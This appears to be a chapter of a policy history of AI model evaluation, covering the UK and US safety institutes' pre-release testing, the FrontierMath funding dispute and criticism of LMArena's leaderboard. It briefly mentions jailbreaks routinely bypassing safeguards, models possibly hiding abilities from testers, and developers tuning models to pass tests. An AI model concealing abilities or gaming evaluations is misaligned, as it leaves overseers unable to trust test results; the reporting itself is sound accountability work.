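According to TIME, officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, the government could have run the models on its own secure computers and examined their internal workings. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

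That November, Clifford told MPs that the institute was not asking for weights "at this stage" because it could do its tests without them. He proposed that governments should test a model at least in the form the public will get. Testers would need the chatbot if the developer plans to offer one, the ability to fine-tune the model if customers will have it, and the whole model if the developer will publish the weights.

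This is a reasonable minimum, and it would have improved on the tests of GPT-4, where ARC could not fine-tune the model. But it doesn't cover the case where someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, and it doesn't let testers look inside a closed model for signs that it is hiding an ability. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute could not confidently rule out all risks with its methods, and that some of the necessary experiments were possible only inside the companies. The institute also lacked the staff and equipment to examine weights at the time, so access to them would not have helped much at first.

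A second dispute was about secrecy. The institute would test models on the companies' own computers, and some researchers feared that a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, and asked about harmless substitutes instead. Irving explained that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This seems sound for general laboratory skills, but tests with substitutes could miss a safeguard that only blocks questions about particular dangerous viruses.

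At Bletchley, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Inflection, Mistral and xAI joined the original three companies. The UK government presented the outcome as an agreement on testing before release, but its written statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), is vague. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and agreed that tests should take place before and after release. They set no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for refusing. Clifford told MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

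By February 2024 the institute had begun testing unreleased models. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, relayed a Financial Times report that developers wanted the institute to work faster and to tell them how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. On the last point, DSIT had already disclaimed any responsibility for release decisions, so the developer would decide what to do about a fault.

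### What the British institute tested

The British institute tested 16 models in its first year, but it seems to have had access to only a few of them before release. The table lists the frontier models that either institute is known to have tested before release in this period.

| Model | Developer | Who tested it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | UK institute | Nothing official; in January 2025 TIME's sources said the test had found no significant new risks |
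| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Anthropic | UK institute, which shared its results with the US institute | That the test had taken place |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Anthropic | Both institutes | A joint technical report |
| o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI | Both institutes | A joint technical report |

Outsiders could learn little from the earlier tests. In spring 2024 the institute also tested models that were already public. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, worked on them, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). (AISI is the abbreviation both institutes used.) But the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted, so no company had to answer for the result.

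The institute often withheld its results and how developers responded to them, citing security and intellectual property. Security is a good reason to withhold instructions for making a weapon, but a weaker one for withholding the name of a model that anyone can already use. The founding paper had promised "publicly accountable evaluations", and ministers could at least demand to see results that were withheld from the public. This was an advantage over the early ARC tests, which were subject to non-disclosure agreements, but this oversight depended on ministers who were also trying to attract investment from AI companies.

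The companies could have refused the tests, but cooperating required little of them and let governments check for dangers that the companies lacked the secret knowledge to check for. It also earned goodwill with governments that might later regulate them. In exchange for access, the institute stayed on good terms with the companies, which Irving told TIME was hard to avoid as long as testing was entirely voluntary. An institute that embarrassed a developer risked losing access to that developer's next model, just as a charity would.

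### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the American institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each set out a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate models, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety.

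FedScoop observed that the agreements went further than the safety commitments sixteen companies had made to the White House by then, because they let the government examine the models. However, they were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They also did not cover Google, Meta or xAI. In effect, the United States now had written agreements with two companies for what Britain had been doing on trust for a year.

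The British institute had the larger team and more practice, but the American one was in a stronger position because most of the leading developers are American companies and Congress could compel them to cooperate. In October 2024 President Biden also instructed the American institute, in a national security memorandum, to test new frontier models and to work on classified evaluations with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The two institutes had agreed that April to coordinate their testing.

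### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first published result of that cooperation was an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model before its release on 22 October 2024, during "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards.

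Calling this exercise "joint" is slightly misleading, because each institute ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called this parallel testing. The design lets two small teams test more in a short time and compare findings afterwards. But when two teams set a model different tasks, they don't replicate each other's work, so neither checks whether the other made a mistake. The institutes published only the American results for biology.

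They found the model better than any other they had tested at software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research. They also found that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards with jailbreaks. The two governments published this finding even though a developer might prefer not to see it in print, which is some evidence that state evaluators could publish awkward results in a voluntary system. The British institute had already reported weak safeguards in the public models it tested that spring, so the problem was not unique to Anthropic.

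The institutes published the report on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic had released the upgraded model, so anyone deciding whether to use the model in those weeks had to do so without the report. Anthropic may have had the findings earlier. The institutes shared their initial findings on o1, OpenAI's next major model, before its release, but in the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said only that the tests had taken place.

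In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate for release. The tests covered only certain domains, and they used a pre-release version of the model, so an updated version might behave differently. The two governments had far more money than ARC, as well as formal agreements, but they still could not be sure they had tested the version the public received, a problem ARC had also faced with GPT-4.

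### Who did the testing

The state institutes drew on the same small pool of people as the charities and the developers. The Taskforce's first researchers came from DeepMind, Microsoft, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, another nonprofit, joined on secondment to design tests of social effects. By May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, up from 23 in February.

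Irving was its most prominent recruit. He had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and an earlier one at OpenAI. In July 2023, a potential recruit had told Hogarth that the government might never get someone like Irving. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer within eight months. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped to set up the Taskforce, left after six months to return to research and advocacy. Hogarth had announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 she had agreed to work with the institute in some other way.

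Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for companies that build them, so a government that refused to hire from developers would have struggled to test anything difficult. DSIT's rules on conflicts of interest offered some protection. Testers leaving to join developers might be a bigger problem than testers coming from them, since someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. The founding paper also envisaged secondments from companies, whose employees would presumably return to them.

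In September 2023 Christiano was running ARC and sitting on the Taskforce's advisory board when the Taskforce chose ARC Evals, a project of his charity, as a partner. In 2024 he joined the American institute, soon after Kelly became director. That December the institute published its tests of o1, a model from OpenAI, where he had once run the alignment team. He had left OpenAI almost four years earlier, so the conflict of interest was slight. Leung, by then chief technology officer of the British institute, had a more recent tie to OpenAI. She had left the company little more than a year before the British institute tested the same model.

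## 2022 to 2026: Epoch AI and LMArena leave their host institutions

METR and the two state institutes look for dangerous abilities in AI models. Epoch AI and LMArena mostly measure how capable the models are, and developers quote their results when they launch a product. Both began inside larger institutions and left around early 2025, Epoch AI to become an independent charity and LMArena to become a company with venture-capital investors. In the same few months, critics accused both of giving large developers undisclosed advantages.

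### Epoch AI leaves its sponsor

Seven researchers, including Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, announced Epoch in June 2022. Epoch wanted to work out when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The research charity Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. Epoch worked closely with that charity's AI governance team and with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which provided one of Epoch's advisers and, in June 2022, $1.96 million.

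Epoch seems to have become independent around the start of 2025. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund still named Rethink Priorities as the charity receiving a $600,000 grant for Epoch, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI*. Epoch calls itself an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit on its *Our Funding* page. The page includes donations from January 2025 but not the $8.5 million Open Philanthropy gave in April, so it probably dates from between those months.

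Epoch AI's mandate widened over the same period. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director gave the mission as "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI", which is much broader than forecasting a date. Epoch says that it does not lobby, recommend policies or take a side on whether AI progress is good.

Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. The largest is $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Since June 2022, Coefficient has given $47.8 million, about 96% of the $50.1 million in listed donations with stated amounts. Epoch no longer needs a sponsor's approval for its work, but it could hardly maintain its present size without Coefficient's funding.

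Developers also pay Epoch. It lists paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of DeepMind's and xAI's models in 2025. Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. The list leaves out some engagements under $30,000 and gives no prices, so readers can't tell from it how much Epoch depends on these clients.

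Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when it expects its work to matter most. It therefore has a small financial interest in these companies while publishing measurements of AI progress. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, so a single benchmark result would hardly affect their value.

### Who owned FrontierMath

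FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them. A model submits its answer as a computer program and gets one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. The test works only while the answers stay secret, because a model that has seen them in training can repeat them without being able to do the mathematics.

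The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch later published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

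Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not receive it in time, so the paper describing the benchmark did not mention OpenAI. Readers had good reason to think that no AI company had the problems. The technology site Ars Technica, for example, wrote that the problems remained unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. A new version of the paper appeared that day, with a line thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Epoch still did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

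That came out in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Its author had heard second-hand that OpenAI held the exercises and answers, and believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known who was paying. To keep the questions from leaking, the mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and Epoch had told them not to discuss problems by email or store them on common online tools, but OpenAI already had a copy.

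Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, answered in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. He wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to the data. He also admitted that Epoch had told some of the contributing mathematicians, but not all, about funding from a developer. In its later official statement, Epoch said the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention "an AI company" but not name OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI insisted on anonymity, but Epoch was responsible for many contributors not knowing that any developer was involved.

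### What the critics feared

The obvious worry was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had made a verbal promise, but not a written one, not to train on the material. Commenters urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise. Another commenter thought a written promise would at least make a breach legally riskier if a whistleblower revealed one.

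OpenAI could also have gained a lot without training on the problems. A developer with its own copy of a hard benchmark can run it on many small experimental models and keep whichever training methods raise the score. If Epoch had kept the problems and graded the finished models itself, OpenAI would have learned only their scores. This objection is more convincing than the one about cheating, because it doesn't require OpenAI to have broken its promise. It also explains why some contributors felt betrayed, since they had hoped to help the world notice dangerous progress in AI and may have helped one company make that progress faster. One participant in the discussion replied that better public information about AI was probably worth some acceleration, but agreed that Epoch had made a mistake.

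A holdout set, meaning problems with solutions that the developer has never seen, would have provided an independent check. Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch already had one. Around the same time, its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified the 25% figure. Glazer believed the score but said Epoch could not vouch for it. Epoch's official statement confirms Glazer's account, describing a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still "finalizing". When OpenAI announced its record, the only evidence was therefore the company's own test on problems it owned.

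Even the holdout was a compromise, because OpenAI would own its 50 problems and receive the questions, though not the solutions. OpenAI could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, but that would be slow and hard to explain as an accident.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It seems to have largely kept the promise to publish. Its funding page now shows that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and, in 2026, commissioned an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking answers to unsolved problems. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, also tells readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that its models are among those tested.

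Epoch has not published how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. One commenter on LessWrong used Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. If so, OpenAI's payment was small compared with Epoch's grants, which included $4.1 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2024. Epoch could probably have afforded to turn down a contract with a secrecy clause, although it might then have had to build a smaller benchmark.

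Epoch's charitable status did not prevent any of this. The group was probably still under Rethink Priorities when it reached its agreement with OpenAI, so the older charity's managers may also have accepted the clause. Tax law does not require a charity to tell people working on a project who funded it.

### How LMArena ranks models

LMArena has also used the names Chatbot Arena and, since 2026, Arena. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. LMArena calls each contest a "battle" and uses the results to rank the models.

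It could simply count how often each model wins, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then rank too high. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports players. It gives each AI model a score and adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. If model A leads model B by d points, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

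1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52%. Near the top of the table, a difference of a few points can determine which company announces that it has the world's best model.

The votes measure which answers people prefer, and those are not always true or safe. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called the site the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation" and observed that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Arena has tried to separate substance from presentation with an optional ranking that adjusts for answers' style and formatting.

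### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

On 17 April 2025 the team announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., to get the resources it needed to improve the site (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup*, 2025). Less than two weeks later it faced its most detailed criticism so far, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their frustration with how rarely one of Cohere's models appeared in battles.

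Their most serious charge was that a developer could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. In a sample of battles from January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included its entries on a separate leaderboard for images.

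Entering many versions helps a developer even if all of them are equally good. If a developer enters ten identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each measured score about 10 points up or down, the highest-scoring copy will finish on average about 15 points above the model's true score. If the versions differ in quality, the developer also gains by choosing the one voters like best.

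Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The experiment was small and the margins of error overlap in both pairs, so chance may explain all of the first gap and much of the second.

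The researchers also argued that large developers received more of the data that volunteers supplied. An estimated 20.4% of the data came from battles involving OpenAI's models, and 19.2% from battles involving Google's. On some days a single model from one of these companies appeared in 34% of battles, whereas no model from the start-up Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Developers that run their own models also see every prompt their models receive, and can learn what Arena's users tend to ask.

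The team tested whether such data helps by training several versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain on other tasks was limited, which suggests the model had learned to produce answers Arena's voters prefer more than it had improved in general.

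The researchers' last complaint was about models that Arena had all but stopped showing without notice. They found 205, while Arena listed 47 as retired. Dropping models can distort the ranking of those that remain, because Bradley-Terry needs a chain of shared opponents to compare two models that never faced each other.

### Arena's reply

Arena denied having a secret policy. In March 2024 it had published its rules on testing unreleased models, and any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for. Arena said large companies entered more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

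This is only a partial answer. Cohere's researchers say they did not learn that companies could test several versions privately until they contacted the organisers in November 2024, and that they entered their own private versions to study the effect. Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple versions before release, which suggests the published rules had not made this clear. Arena also said in its defence that it had always published scores only for publicly available models, but this confirms the central charge, since a developer that dropped 26 versions would never have to show their scores. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 for Meta.

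Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to estimate the benefit of picking the best of several versions, and Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much they assumed the versions varied. The paper is inconsistent on this, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. If scores are normally distributed, those gains would require standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

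The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena's 11 points are the gain from luck, which fresh votes remove. Fresh votes don't remove the gain from choosing the version that voters like best, and Arena did not think they should, because helping developers find their best model is one of its purposes. That choice does no harm to readers who want to know which model Arena's voters prefer, but it can mislead those who want to know which company has made the most capable model, because a developer that tries 27 versions has an edge over an equally skilled rival that tries one.

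Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they first appear. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the site, not 8.8%. In the paper, 8.9% is the share of fully open-source models, and another 29.7% went to models that anyone can download but whose makers have not fully disclosed how they built them. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also noted that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so a gain there does not prove an equal gain with human voters. This is a fair point, although the researchers report that ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with those on the main site.

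Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena agreed to neither, but said it would clearly mark retired models. It also said that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 versions would have triggered the label if they all ran at once, but Google's 10 would not have.

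### Investors and customers

All of these practices began before Arena had shareholders. Cohere complained five months before the team announced the company, and the researchers counted Meta's private versions in March 2025, while Chatbot Arena was still a university project that sold nothing. Singh and colleagues thought the problems had probably built up gradually through concessions to large companies. A leaderboard needs the best-known models to attract visitors, which gives their makers influence over any organiser, commercial or not. The founders may also have had investors in mind by then, since they announced a large funding round five weeks after announcing the company.

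| Date announced | Raised | Lead investors | Valuation | Annualised revenue at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | $600 million | None from its paid service, which launched in September |
| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis, UC Investments | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

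The valuations come from Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025), Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). LMArena raised $450 million in 17 months, nine times the total donations that Epoch lists for a period of more than four years.

UC Investments, which manages money for the University of California, bought shares in Arena just after Arena left the university. The university will therefore gain if the company does well. The Alignment Research Center, by contrast, probably gave METR a grant when the two separated, and could expect no profit from it.

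In May 2025 LMArena, later renamed Arena, promised to stay neutral, open and transparent, and wrote that commercial sustainability should "never come at the cost of community trust". Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had wider ambitions for the company, including private versions of the site for regulated industries and an "Arena-tested" label that would work as a seal of approval. Such a label would change the company's mandate considerably, because buyers would take it as a judgement that a product was fit to use, not just a report of what visitors liked. By October 2026 Arena was also measuring factual accuracy and performance on longer tasks, and had released an "Alignment Index" of how AI deviates from human values in real use.

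The bigger change is that the companies Arena ranks are now among its customers. In September 2025 Arena began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. By June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), though customers pay for what they use and could stop at any time. No public evidence shows that paying improves a model's rank. But the rules that critics disputed in 2025, on how many versions a developer may test and how often its models appear, now affect Arena's income as well as its reputation.

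Epoch also measures the models of companies that pay it, so it has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. Its legal form mainly adds protection against a sale, since a developer could buy Arena but not Epoch.

Disclosure would have helped more than a different legal form in the disputes of 2025. If Epoch had named OpenAI at the start, mathematicians could have declined to take part and readers could have discounted the o3 score. OpenAI would still have had the problems to practise on, however, and only different contract terms, such as a large holdout set from the beginning, could have prevented that. Stating the number of versions tested beside each Arena score would let readers allow for the advantage of testing many, but it would not give smaller developers more of the data.

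The people who do the work also need to know about such arrangements. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said in 2026 that many people still see it as "like an open-source project" and don't realise that it makes money. Some of them presumably vote on the site, and Arena uses those votes to produce what it sells to developers.

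## 2025 to 2026: Both state institutes are renamed, and the American one stops publishing

While Epoch AI and LMArena were leaving their hosts, the British and American governments renamed their own evaluators and gave them new mandates. Each institute stayed in its existing department, and no legislature voted on either change. In Britain, the new mandate mostly covered testing the institute was already doing. The American institute also kept testing, but by late 2026 the public could see very little of what it found.

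### Britain: crime in, bias out

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on risks "with security implications", such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

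Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their makers had published the weights. He kept one of the original concerns. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

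In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is nearly right about the institute's testing, since its published tests already leaned towards security in 2024. But it is wrong about the institute's mandate, because in 2023 the government had promised to explore social harms such as bias and misinformation. Before February 2025, an MP could have quoted that promise and asked why the institute was not testing for bias. After that, the minister could reply that the institute's focus was security.

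Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. He did not say that either involved testing frontier models for bias before release. If neither does, nobody in the British government is now responsible for that testing.

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, had a different worry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a sign that Britain wanted to use frontier AI for defence. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the British institute investigating the risks, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear these systems before they were ready. Khlaaf thought the evaluations had to be insulated from partnerships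 with industry.

Kyle took the opposite view of those partnerships, telling Parliament that the institute's work was rooted in them. Under a voluntary system, he had little choice but to rely on them. Only a legal power to demand models would give Khlaaf the insulation she asked for. The fear of superficial scrutiny seems less justified now than in 2025, at least for models' safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since published several weaknesses that the institute found in their models. Those disclosures do little to ease concerns about military use, about which the public has much less information.

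### The United States: from safety to standards

The American change was larger. In late May 2025, the Trump administration was planning to rename its institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

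Lutnick presented the change as a break with the Biden years. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, he had described the institute as a place to find out whether a model had been checked and was safe. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "And we're not going to regulate it." The institute had never regulated anything, so his promise to innovators meant little change in practice.

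The table sets the old mandates beside the new ones.

| Mandate | Risks to study | Models | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, November 2023 | Criminal and hostile use, bias and other social effects, weak safeguards, loss of control | The most advanced | Helping the country adopt AI by making it safer |
| UK, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, dangers from the models themselves | Any country's, open or closed | Research on crime with the Home Office |
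| US, November 2023 | Emerging risks and known harms, with no fixed list | Not specified | Standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content |
| US, June 2025 | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | American and adversaries' | Voluntary standards; acting as industry's main contact in government; guarding against burdensome foreign regulation |

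The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. A tester can show that a model helps someone write a computer virus, but it is much harder to show in advance that a model would escape its developer's control. Loss of control is also missing from the American list. Lutnick did tell the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. The list begins with "such as", so the centre's staff could still study the same behaviour in an American model, though no line in the mandate tells them to.

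The last column of the table may matter more for the centre's credibility. Britain had removed AI promotion from its evaluator's duties in 2023. The United States now asked one small office to test American companies' models, serve as those companies' first contact in government, and represent US interests against foreign rules that might burden them. If the office publicly reported a dangerous flaw in an American model, it would give foreign regulators an argument for the rules it is supposed to resist.

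Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates on AI policy, was more positive. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks from both domestic and foreign models. He also urged lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority, which would have been harder to request while complaining that its mission was lost.

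Carson was largely right about the testing. The centre kept running a taskforce of experts from the defence, energy and health agencies that tests models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the group had grown by May 2026. According to the Miami Herald, the centre also said that month that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

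### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns was a well-regarded researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department changed its mind while Burns was still being onboarded. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Burns "was ousted just four days into his tenure". The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided on a different direction.

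Many people suspected that the reason was Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. A more innocent explanation is that Burns had just come from Anthropic and would have had to oversee tests of its models and its competitors'. But the department surely knew this when it chose him, and it has not offered this explanation.

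Fall resigned on 20 July after three months as director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and a Commerce official said his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". In April, however, the department's spokesman had announced him as the centre's "next Director" without suggesting the job was temporary. The department gave Johnson no explanation, according to *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Khanna listed Fall among the people the White House had ousted, but the public evidence that he was ousted is weaker than the evidence for Burns.

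NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting director, less than three weeks after taking charge of NIST. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

### More access, on paper

During Fall's short tenure the centre gained access to more developers. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models before and after release. The department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre now had agreements with five of the leading American developers, up from two under President Biden, but not with Meta.

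Later that month the announcement disappeared from the department's website. Its page first showed an error message and then redirected to the centre's general page, which did not mention the terms. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cites a Reuters report that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The agreements probably survived. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's partnerships with both the American centre and the British institute, and people familiar with the centre said that summer that it was still testing frontier models.

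Access did not give the centre much influence, though. That summer the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a news analysis from July, describes the centre as peripheral to those decisions. It had apparently tested the Anthropic model only days before the company took it offline, and Fall had briefings on the model's abilities. But the decision-makers were senior political figures, including the treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff and outside business leaders.

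### The order to stop publishing

The White House had meanwhile begun to build a second testing system. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Since 2025 the centre's mandate had been to lead unclassified tests of dangerous abilities. In principle the two systems could coexist, with the centre doing the public science and the NSA the classified work.

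A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied this and called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

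The officials said they worried that criminals or hostile states might use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This worry has some basis, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks would also help attackers. But testers can leave out the details and still publish the overall result, as the two governments did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Rivalry within the government may also have played a part, since some officials thought the new order gave other agencies work that the centre was already doing.

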